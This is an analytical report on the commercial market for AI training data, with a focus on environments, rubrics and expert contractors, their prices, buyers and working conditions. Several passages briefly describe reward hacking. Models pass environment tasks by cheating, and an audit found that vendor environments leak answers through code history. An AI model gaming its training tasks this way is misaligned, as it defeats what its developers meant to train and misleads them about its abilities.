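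Lazarus links Mercor's purchase of Deeptune to labs' demand for replicas of office software where their agents can practise. Foody told her that Mercor already led the market for environments, but gave no revenue figures for them to support this. In November, Foody (2026) gave a somewhat different reason in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which presents Deeptune as part of a plan to test and train agents for ordinary companies. Mercor may therefore have bought Deeptune partly to serve companies that were not yet its customers.

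Four months before the acquisition, hackers used a weakness in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package, to steal an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. The data included contractors' passport scans and Social Security numbers, along with internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement-learning systems. Because Mercor's customers compete with one another, leaking their records is as damaging to the company as leaking contractors' personal information. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July.

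Foody told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had since expanded its relationship with Mercor. Meta's absence seems to contradict this, unless he doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's run rate doubled between roughly March and June, so other customers more than replaced whatever Meta had been spending. Lazarus suggests that those customers may have had no other source for so many experts.

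Depending on so few buyers is still risky. The Australian annotation company Appen once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025, as customers left and training methods changed. Mercor is looking for new buyers abroad, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to win Chinese model developers.

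On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Part of the money went to employees selling their shares. Mercor has not disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), so the sum available for building environments is unknown.

The valuation is about ten times Mercor's June run rate and, at its gross margin of 33%, about thirty times its annualized gross profit. Investors who pay that much are counting on future business that may differ greatly from today's. 周 reports that Mercor forecast revenue of nearly $69 billion for 2030, with 57% from the 2,000 largest companies and less than a third from model developers. A third would still be $23 billion, so Mercor also expects labs to spend far more than they do now. But because the valuation rests mainly on expected 2030 sales to other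 customers, such as banks and manufacturers, it is weak evidence of what labs want in 2026.

### Anthropic's billion dollars

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest reported budget for them. In October ForkLog, a news site summarising the report, described the amount as up to $1 billion for building and operating virtual applications, which could include running costs and work by Anthropic's own staff. ForkLog also gave a figure of about $1 billion for OpenAI in 2025, but that covered both human experts and environments.

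An investor's estimate from four months later is much lower. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), Wing VC estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and expects that spending to grow three to five times into 2026. At that rate, $50 million would become $150 million to $250 million, and even $90 million would reach at most $450 million.

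Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and founders told Barber and Denain that contracts often run to seven figures a quarter. Twelve contracts at $1 million to $5 million a quarter would cost between $48 million and $240 million a year. This range leaves out environments from large vendors such as Surge and Mercor, and Wing VC's estimate covers only two kinds of environment, so neither figure rules out a total of $1 billion. But spending in the low hundreds of millions on outside specialists fits the reported contracts better, and would still be several times what Anthropic spent in 2025.

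### Human data and computing costs

Even $1 billion may be a small part of a lab's budget. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about this because they count different things.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenue of data vendors such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. According to their footnotes, the computing cost covers only each model's final training run. It excludes the cost of building data centres and of earlier research, including experiments and abandoned runs.

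The data side of the ratio has no such limit, because vendors' revenue includes data for experiments and for models that labs never released. Some of Scale's revenue comes from governments and businesses that don't train frontier models. The ratio therefore compares nearly everything vendors sold with a small part of what labs spent on computing.

Zhu and Kang report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. Total spending on data can't have grown 88-fold. If Scale's revenue rose by 160% to $870 million, it was about $335 million in 2023, and 88 times that is more than $29 billion. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, so they may have averaged the vendors' growth rates.

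Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose training costs are public. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing for reinforcement learning and used about 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for computing. They note that the data would still cost more than the computing if their data prices were ten times too high. But the $100 price is for an example labelled by a person. A developer that took problems with known answers from existing collections, or had another model write them, would have paid far less.

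Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that computing costs far exceed spending on environments. They compare Anthropic's $1 billion with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. They count far more computing than Zhu and Kang do, including experiments, and far less data, since they omit preference labels and other expert work. The two figures also come from different companies. Barber and Denain note that Anthropic is smaller, but argue that the gap between the figures is too wide for this to matter.

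In 2025, OpenAI's computing cost nine or ten times as much as the company planned to spend on experts and environments. Barber and Denain's $19 billion is roughly double the computing cost for 2025, which was therefore about $9.5 billion. The planned spending on experts and environments was about $1 billion. The gap is likely to widen if OpenAI's forecasts are right. The company expects its computing costs for research to rise from roughly $30 billion in 2026 to $121 billion by 2028, according to Claw Times, which relays figures from The Wall Street Journal. ForkLog's figure for OpenAI's spending on experts and environments in 2030 is $8 billion.

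Zhu and Kang could still be right about the final training runs of 2024, but labs have since used much more computing for reinforcement learning, which has changed the comparison even on their narrow definition. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, more than most tasks cost to buy. A lab in that position has good reason to pay extra for a better task, because a bad one wastes the computing as well as the purchase price.

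### Sales without a product split

Of these figures, only Scale's count of new projects separates preference labels from rubrics or environments. Mercor's 91% describes who its customers are, but not what they bought. The two-thirds that it pays to contractors doesn't show what they produced either, because a lawyer paid by the hour can cost the same whether she is comparing answers or writing criteria. The Information described the contractors behind the growth of Handshake and Mercor as lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who "grade the answers AI models generate", which could describe work on any of these products except, perhaps, the software in an environment.

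A vendor can sell the same environment to several labs but usually has to pay for each new hour of expert work, so rising profit margins could in principle indicate a shift toward environments. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027. But margins also rise when a vendor charges more or pays its contractors less, and Mercor's forecast depends partly on selling to different customers.

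Even a full breakdown of revenue could support both Siddharth and Chen. Suppose labs spent $1 billion on preference labels and almost nothing on rubrics and environments in 2024, then $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion in 2026. The share spent on labels would have fallen from nearly 100% to 40%, even though the amount rose by a fifth.

Vendors' sales can also fall without any change in how labs train their models. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 using helpfulness labels made by a model, so no vendor earned anything from them.

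## Interviews with buyers and sellers

The people who negotiate data contracts know what a lab ordered and how much it paid, details that revenue figures don't include. Some have described the market anonymously, mostly to writers asking about environments rather than preference labels.

### Two accounts of a private market

Barber and Denain published their interviews in early 2026. They spoke with nine people on calls and received written answers from nine others, all of whom worked at environment start-ups, frontier labs or newer labs ("neolabs"). Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. Barber and Denain don't explain how they found their interviewees or how many came from each group. Most of the people they quote are founders of environment start-ups or researchers at newer labs, and they attribute none of the prices to anyone at a frontier lab. The quotations are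 anonymous, so a reader can't tell how many different people they come from.

Kourabi and Patel write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Their January 2026 article is market reporting. They rarely identify their sources, and they introduce many claims with "we believe" or "we think". They describe individual labs in much more detail than Barber and Denain, who borrow some of their figures. The price of a simple website copy, for instance, appears in both articles because Barber and Denain took it from Kourabi and Patel.

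Founders know what they charge and why customers reject their work, but they see little of the rest of the market. According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all environment companies are young start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Neither article can therefore establish market shares. Founders also don't always know how customers use their products. When Barber and Denain asked how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples to imitate, one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

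The interviews also don't show whether labs were buying fewer preference labels, because the questions were about environments. Barber and Denain write only that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing "now also sell" environments.

### Prices

One founder told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a researcher at a newer lab gave the same range. An especially complex software-engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

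Prices for environments vary even more. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would have cost about $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. The tasks can easily cost more than the software. For example, 200 tasks at $500 each would add $100,000 to the cost of a $20,000 website.

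In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an Interconnects account of a trip in spring 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert says he had heard of Anthropic or OpenAI spending more than $10 million on a single environment, over thirty times the price of the Slack copy. That figure could be consistent with the other prices if it includes the tasks, since 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million. He had also heard that total spending came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is close to what the reported contracts with specialist vendors imply.

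Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The researcher at the newer lab had seen some for $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each, while a founder said seven figures or more was common. Frontier labs may sign the larger contracts, but the interviews don't establish this.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A start-up with three potential customers would therefore earn more from one exclusive sale than from selling the same environment to all three. This fits Kourabi and Patel's report that most of these companies sell under exclusive contracts. Exclusivity could also explain much of the range in task prices, because a task that costs $400 when several labs share it would cost $1,600 to $2,000 under an exclusive deal.

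Chinese prices from November 2026 are broadly similar. In Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data vendors, several people familiar with the industry say that one record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430), and a record of a complete piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The comparison with American prices is loose because these are recordings of people at work rather than tasks with graders. An order for 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost $1.4 million to $4.3 million, about the size of the larger American contracts.

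Huxiu also reports that vendors base their prices on what an expert normally earns for similar work and how long the job will take, then add the cost of writing the grading criteria, building the environment and checking for errors. Some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, and a few need more than 100, which raises the price.

A high price doesn't guarantee that the money reaches an expert. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The subcontractors labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest.

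### When a cheap task is a false economy

Besides buying a task, a lab pays for the computing needed to use it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) explains how Mechanize estimated this computing at $2,400 per task. The paper uses the estimate to argue that labs should pay more for tasks, which would benefit Mechanize as a seller.

They based their estimate on the length of a rollout, which they expected to reach about 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They priced these at $15 per million, the amount xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4, because a lab could sell the computing instead of using it for training. At that price, one rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. If the lab uses the task in five training runs, including experiments, the computing costs $2,400.

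A $200 task therefore costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so a tenfold increase in the purchase price raises the total cost by only about 70%. Erdil and colleagues conclude that buying cheaper tasks makes little sense if it leads to a worse training run.

How much worse depends on how many of the $200 tasks are faulty and how soon the lab notices. The table assumes that half of them are useless and that all of the $2,000 tasks work.

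| | $200 tasks | $2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and computing, per task | $2,600 | $4,400 |
| Cost per working task if the lab never notices the faults | $5,200 | $4,400 |
| Cost per working task if the lab drops faulty tasks after one run | $3,280 | $4,400 |

The expensive tasks are the better buy only if the lab keeps training on the faulty ones. The lab can easily spot a task that no rollout passes, but one that the model passes by cheating is much harder to spot because the scores look normal. Training on such a task does more harm than just wasting money.

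The $2,400 figure, an August 2025 forecast for about a year later, is also less certain than it looks. At the time, Erdil and colleagues put the average rollout at around 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs. They say they took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts at each question for R1-Zero. With groups of 16, even the longer rollouts they forecast would cost only $600 over five runs. Using the $2,000 task would then cost $2,600 in total, compared with $800 for the $200 task, so the case for paying extra would be much weaker. But tasks that involve several agents working together could cost far more than $2,400 to run.

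Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars for a typical task by about August 2026. Barber and Denain found prices still mostly below $2,000, but those prices date from halfway through the forecast period. The Chinese prices in November were no higher, but they don't show what the richest American labs were paying by then.

### What buyers ask for

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important requirement, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. One founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking and repair.

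Buyers also set a minimum pass rate. Several interviewees mentioned 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These requirements differ slightly, because a vendor that tests with 64 rollouts would wrongly reject about a quarter of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%, and about 8% of them with 128 rollouts. The minimum exists partly because a task with no successful rollouts may be impossible. One founder would accept a pass rate of zero if a second expert had solved the task without seeing the answer.

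A set of tasks also needs a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested including tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it begins to solve the hardest. The lab might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A researcher at a newer lab also wanted the tasks to draw on shared skills, so that learning one task would help with others.

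Interviewees said demand was moving from mathematics and coding puzzles to office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One said that mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematical tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. Coding remained a large market, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers were acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they could turn into environments. Coding tasks were also changing, from fixing one bug until the tests pass to working across a code repository, an editor and a system for tracking jobs. This makes grading harder, since many solutions can pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others.

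One researcher at a lab complained that most vendors use AI to throw together a buggy website, resulting in "a large amount of useless bad environments". According to Huxiu, models often failed tasks during 2025 because the underlying software broke, sometimes because too many copies were running at once. Such failures were much less common by late 2026, but many vendors were still delivering recordings in which a person had set every step in advance. These recordings may have no response if a model tries a different route.

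To make simulated offices more realistic, some Chinese vendors buy the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

Labs increasingly test what they receive. According to both of Huxiu's reports, Chinese buyers train a model with and without a vendor's data and compare the results. They blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. The investment firm Wing VC similarly found that American labs choose environment vendors based more on their effect on research than on formal purchasing procedures. Such tests would be better evidence of the products' value than any interview, but labs run them internally.

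Labs still buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But labs also train models to imitate the successful rollouts. One founder said that labs behind the frontier are particularly interested in this, because reinforcement learning is hard to run on a large scale. Environments used this way supply the kind of sample answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT, and have little to do with preference labels.

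### How three American labs reportedly buy

Anthropic buys from many small companies. Kourabi and Patel report that it is often a new vendor's first customer and offers exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments. They suggest that it wants enough competing vendors to make some environments interchangeable and cheap, with the vendors' investors covering part of the cost. To manage so many suppliers, Anthropic apparently requires most of them to build on particular software frameworks and has set up its own vendor platform. The motive is Kourabi and Patel's guess, but the requirement is consistent with it, because a company that expected to rely on a single supplier would have little reason to impose common standards.

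OpenAI is thought to use fewer vendors but to spend more on data overall. Kourabi and Patel attribute the higher spending to the number of projects it runs at once, including computer use, mathematics, coding and the behaviour of the consumer version of ChatGPT. Wing VC considers Anthropic the largest single buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Both claims can be true because OpenAI also spends heavily on other kinds of data.

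OpenAI still pays experts to make comparisons, at least for evaluation. It created GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, with experts who averaged 14 years of experience. Graders compare the model's work with a human professional's and pick the better one. OpenAI uses these preference labels to measure a model rather than train it.

Researchers on separate teams at Google DeepMind buy environments for their own projects, mainly in coding, computer use and machine learning. Google has less need for imitation office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has kept Google from training on that information. They also report that Google has made it harder for others to collect data from products such as Gmail, and so harder to copy them.

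### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also have Chinese customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve the labs' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they cite no documents. The evidence about Mercor, which emerged in November 2026, is better. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk connected nine American data companies with work for Chinese labs, but did not find that all of them had sold environments. The Information reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to find customers abroad.

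The amounts are much less certain. EconoTimes also summarises a Forbes report that China's six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes that estimate and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments.

Huxiu's report on subcontracting puts China's budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or less than $300 million. That is less than the $500 million the six labs are estimated to spend on American vendors, so either at least one estimate is wrong or they cover different things. The larger figure may include cheaper labelling, and the smaller one may cover only purchases within China.

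Staff at Chinese labs told Lambert that the domestic data industry was fairly poor and that it was often better to make environments themselves. But his hosts were mostly researchers, who he noticed tended to see business matters as someone else's responsibility, so they may not have known everything their companies bought. Six months later, Huxiu reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases during 2026 and that DeepSeek had created a job for buying data.

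A vendor told Huxiu that Moonshot seldom buys from outside. This is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's belief that environments from Surge were very important to Kimi. Moonshot may have changed its approach after 2025, or the Chinese vendor may not have known about Moonshot's American contracts.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that Chinese vendors still supply environments that models can cheat in, and that labs assign too few people to find the faults because checking slows development. They base the second claim on conversations with lab employees, but they are also proposing to do the checking themselves. They add that two-thirds of the environments in a set released by the electronics company Xiaomi leaked information through the code's change history, so environments from well-known companies can be faulty too.

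### Making data in-house

Barber and Denain give several reasons for labs to make more of their own environments. A lab that does so avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret, and in some fields, such as AI research, its own staff are the experts. Newer labs such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, can also build tasks from what their users do.

OpenAI has been building its own human-data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, according to Kourabi and Patel. Contractors' work already passed through OpenAI's private platform, Feather. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it was founded.

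A lab could save some money by hiring contractors directly, but the savings are limited. Mercor keeps about 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying its contractors. A lab that hired the same people at the same rates would save at most that amount, and would have to pay for its own recruitment, software and quality control. Vendors can also find people quickly. One founder said, "They have the guys." A lab that suddenly needs several hundred tax accountants may also not want to employ them for long.

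Chinese companies may have more to gain. Alibaba and ByteDance recruit professionals through their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that they pay 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours. Vendors can charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record, though part of that covers checking and other costs, and the material may be quite different from what the platforms collect.

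A lab can also expand the data it has already bought. Huxiu describes labs that buy 100,000 items and turn them into 300,000 by varying their form, and Kourabi and Patel expect labs to be generating coding tasks automatically from existing software. A vendor can't sell the same material to a lab twice, so once it has covered one branch of law, it has to find experts in another. Mercor, which hopes to sell labs more data, sees plenty of room for new material, estimating that frontier labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they will need.

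## Job adverts, pay and workers' accounts

Once a vendor has sold labs the expertise of one profession, it has to recruit from another. Vendors advertise these jobs publicly, and some contractors talk to reporters despite strict confidentiality agreements. The adverts and accounts show who does the work and on what terms, but they don't reliably show how much of each product labs buy.

### Engineers, task writers and reviewers

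The term "AI trainer" covers engineers who build environments, professionals who write tasks and rubrics, and reviewers who check what the professionals have written.

Building an environment mostly takes engineering skill, but one founder told Barber and Denain that "domain knowledge and expert level prompting" matter more than machine-learning skill for writing good tasks. The accountant with the chair invoice, for example, has to know that a company should pay only for what arrived, at the price it agreed. To make the task worth buying, she also has to guess what a current model will overlook. A researcher at a newer lab thought that a heavy user of the coding tool Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. These are a few people's opinions, not a comparison of tasks written by people with different backgrounds.

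Reviewer may be the hardest job to fill. Another founder said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. The founder called maintaining quality while growing the industry's main bottleneck. A researcher wondered how a vendor can tell whether its contractors are "just using LLMs".

Vendors interviewed for *Feeding the machine* said that labs most want data from fields where the work is valuable and a grader can check it. Software engineering came first, followed by finance and consulting. Law was popular too, although legal work is harder to check. The adverts also seek nuclear engineers, animal trainers and, in one case, experts in the humour of young North American teenagers.

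### Making a rubric

The fullest account of the work is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York magazine by Josh Dzieza, one of the two reporters behind *Feeding the machine*. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms.

One of them, Katya, joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people wrote requests that a user might make. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Elsewhere, it is not unusual for workers to spend ten hours or more on one rubric. Some contractors grade other people's rubrics, and some use the rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers. Others write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer as if the chatbot were thinking it through. The ideal answers and the reasoning are examples to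 imitate, much like those OpenAI bought for InstructGPT, so a single project can produce both this older kind of data and the newer rubrics.

Labs sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so the contractor has to find a "stumper", a request that makes the model fail. Models fail in unexpected places, and one worker who tried to stump them with requests for inventory dashboards found this much harder than it sounds.

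For longer tasks, Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company. It gives them email accounts, calendars and chat software and asks for a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. One worker described spending several 16-hour days on this work. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with new rubrics and ideal answers. Workers saw references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133". If Mercor numbers these worlds consecutively, its consultants alone had produced more than 13,000 documents.

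Mercor tracks contractors with a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers and, if they stop typing for a few minutes, asks whether they are working. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said projects became more demanding as they went on, while the time allowed and the pay went down. The target for the worker with the inventory dashboards fell from eight hours per task to five, then three and a half. She switched off the tracker, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that would defeat them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris also switched off the tracker, but he did it to work unpaid because he feared losing his place if he went over the target.

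Both responses make the product worse or harder to price. Labs pay for human expertise, but in the dashboard case they received work partly written by a model. Vendors forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep AI-written text out. Unpaid work makes rubrics look quicker to produce than they are, which may encourage more unrealistic targets.

Projects also stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she joined and cancelled it within the week. Contractors who lose their place on Surge AI's platform often get no message and find an empty page where the tasks used to be. People in the industry told Dzieza that this happens because of how labs buy data. For example, a lab notices that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of data from chemists, and pauses the work while it tests whether the data helps. The lab may then decide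 that it has enough, or it may ask for something slightly different, which takes longer than the vendor had allowed for, so the vendor cuts pay or hurries people.

This explanation fits what Chinese vendors told Huxiu about labs testing data before buying more. It also suggests that writing rubrics is less steady work than preference labeling used to be, because each order targets a particular weakness in a particular model. But Dzieza's interviews don't establish that, because preference projects at Surge and Scale also had a reputation for ending abruptly.

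The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because people with complaints may have been more eager to talk to Dzieza and many interviewees worked for one company. But a senior employee of a large data company confirmed the general arrangement, saying that every vendor finds a way not to "make promises to people". Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, didn't dispute it. She said that projects can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from workers who had expected a full-time job.

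### Cuts at xAI and Scale AI

Reports that labs were replacing generalist annotators with specialists are based largely on two companies. The clearest case is xAI, which employs its own "AI tutors". On 12 September 2025 it told at least 500 of them that it was laying them off, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, citing Business Insider. That was about a third of the 1,500-person team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the message they received: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". On 13 September xAI announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

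xAI went on to recruit specialists. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) found adverts in March for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. By early June, xAI had paused hiring specialists as well, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. A tenfold expansion from 100 specialists would have meant 1,000, so xAI either started with fewer than 100 or fell short of its target.

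The xAI case is good evidence of a change in who does the work. It only weakly supports a change in what workers produce, because xAI's call for specialists said they would provide "inputs, labels and annotations", which could include preference labels.

Scale AI's cuts are harder to interpret. In July 2025 it laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Outlook Business' *Scale AI Lays Off 14% of Staff Amid Revamp* reports that Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, blamed the cuts on expanding too fast, which had created "too many layers". His memo, which Hayden Field reported for The Verge, also mentioned shifts in market demand. But Scale had just lost work from several labs because of Meta's investment, and that loss would have forced cuts whatever the labs wanted to buy next.

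In October Scale closed a team in Dallas that did generalist work, such as improving how chatbots write. This time it did cite an industry shift towards expert work. The team had just over a dozen members, according to Telecomlive's *ScaleAI, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. A Scale spokesperson called the team a "small experimental onsite program", as quoted in *Scale AI Layoff* (Vaswani, 2025). *Scale AI fires an entire team months after Meta's $14.3-bn investment* (Paul, 2025) reports that Scale also invited the dismissed workers to join Outlier, its platform for freelance data work, which suggests that it still had uses for generalists.

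A statement from OpenAI, one of Scale's customers, is more informative than either of Scale's cuts. In June 2025 a spokesperson said OpenAI had begun to reduce its reliance on Scale before the Meta deal because it wanted more specialised data for more advanced models (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, Fortune, 2025). The statement may have been partly diplomatic, and Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Still, by this account OpenAI was looking for specialists before the upheaval that makes the rest of that year difficult to interpret.

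Specialist hiring appears to have mostly grown alongside a large generalist workforce rather than replacing it. In late 2025 about 5,000 people on a Mercor project for Meta were tagging whatever appeared in Instagram videos, roughly ten times as many workers as xAI had dismissed. A year later, 70% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, were not experts.

### Advertised rates

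In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Specialists in condensed matter physics could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. A year earlier Surge AI had offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

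These rates are at the top of a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects pay rates from vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The table gives the median rates at the highest- and lowest-paying platforms in each of four fields.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) |
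| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The $400 offer is therefore almost three times the typical rate at the best-paying platform for law. Some of the gaps in the table arise because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among jobs open to people in the United States, the best-paying platform for the typical kind of work advertises more than four times as much as the worst.

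The medians count each advert once, whether a vendor fills it with 5,000 people or a single surgeon, so they may be far above what the typical contractor gets. The adverts also mix the three jobs. Software engineers at $120 an hour may be writing coding tasks or grading a model's code, and the rate can't be used to work out what a vendor pays someone to build an environment.

Generalists earn much less than experts. *AI model training needs are changing*, a summary of a 2025 pay report by the staffing firm HireArt, puts entry-level generalists in the United States at $12.50 to $15.50 an hour and leading medical experts at $60 to more than $180. HireArt concludes that experts are displacing generalists. It drew on more than 150 sources, including a survey of workers, job adverts and its own records. However, HireArt has an interest in this conclusion because it places such workers, and it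 was Scale's staffing partner for the team in Dallas.

Hiring experts instead of generalists raises the cost of every kind of human data, and buying rubrics instead of preference labels raises the cost per item further. If a rubric takes ten hours to write, it costs about $150 in pay for a generalist and $1,410 for a lawyer paid $141 an hour. In the same ten hours, a lawyer who takes 1.9 minutes to choose between two answers, the median in *JudgmentBench*, would produce more than 300 preference labels.

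### What workers receive

Contractors can earn little despite high hourly rates, because they spend many hours waiting for work. Foody wrote in November 2026 of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". They can't all be getting paid regularly, because the $14 million a week that Mercor was paying contractors in May would come to $2.80 for each of five million people.

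The network probably includes everyone who has signed up and perhaps passed an interview. Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 people work each week, which is 0.6% of the network. Dividing $14 million a week among them gives about $470 each, or less than five hours of work at $100 an hour. The two figures are from different months and individual pay varies enormously, but the average is hard to reconcile with most of these people working anything like full time at expert rates.

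The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) uses the number 30,000 differently, reporting that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors during all of 2025. With projects as short as Katya's, a company would need to hire many more people in a year than it has working in any one week, so one of the two claims may be a misreading of the other.

Vendors have good reason to build networks much larger than they need. An automated interview costs them little, they don't pay contractors who are waiting for work, and a surplus of approved workers ensures that someone will always take a task at once. Katya applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three. On her second project, supervisors announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to complete as many as possible before they ran out. So many educated people put up with this because other jobs have become harder to get. By August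 2025, Handshake's jobs network had 16% fewer postings than a year before, and each received 26% more applications.

Rates can also fall while the work stays the same. The 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos earned $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has been in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks confidentiality agreements keep pay down because contractors can't tell the next vendor what they have done.

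Some workers are paid well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

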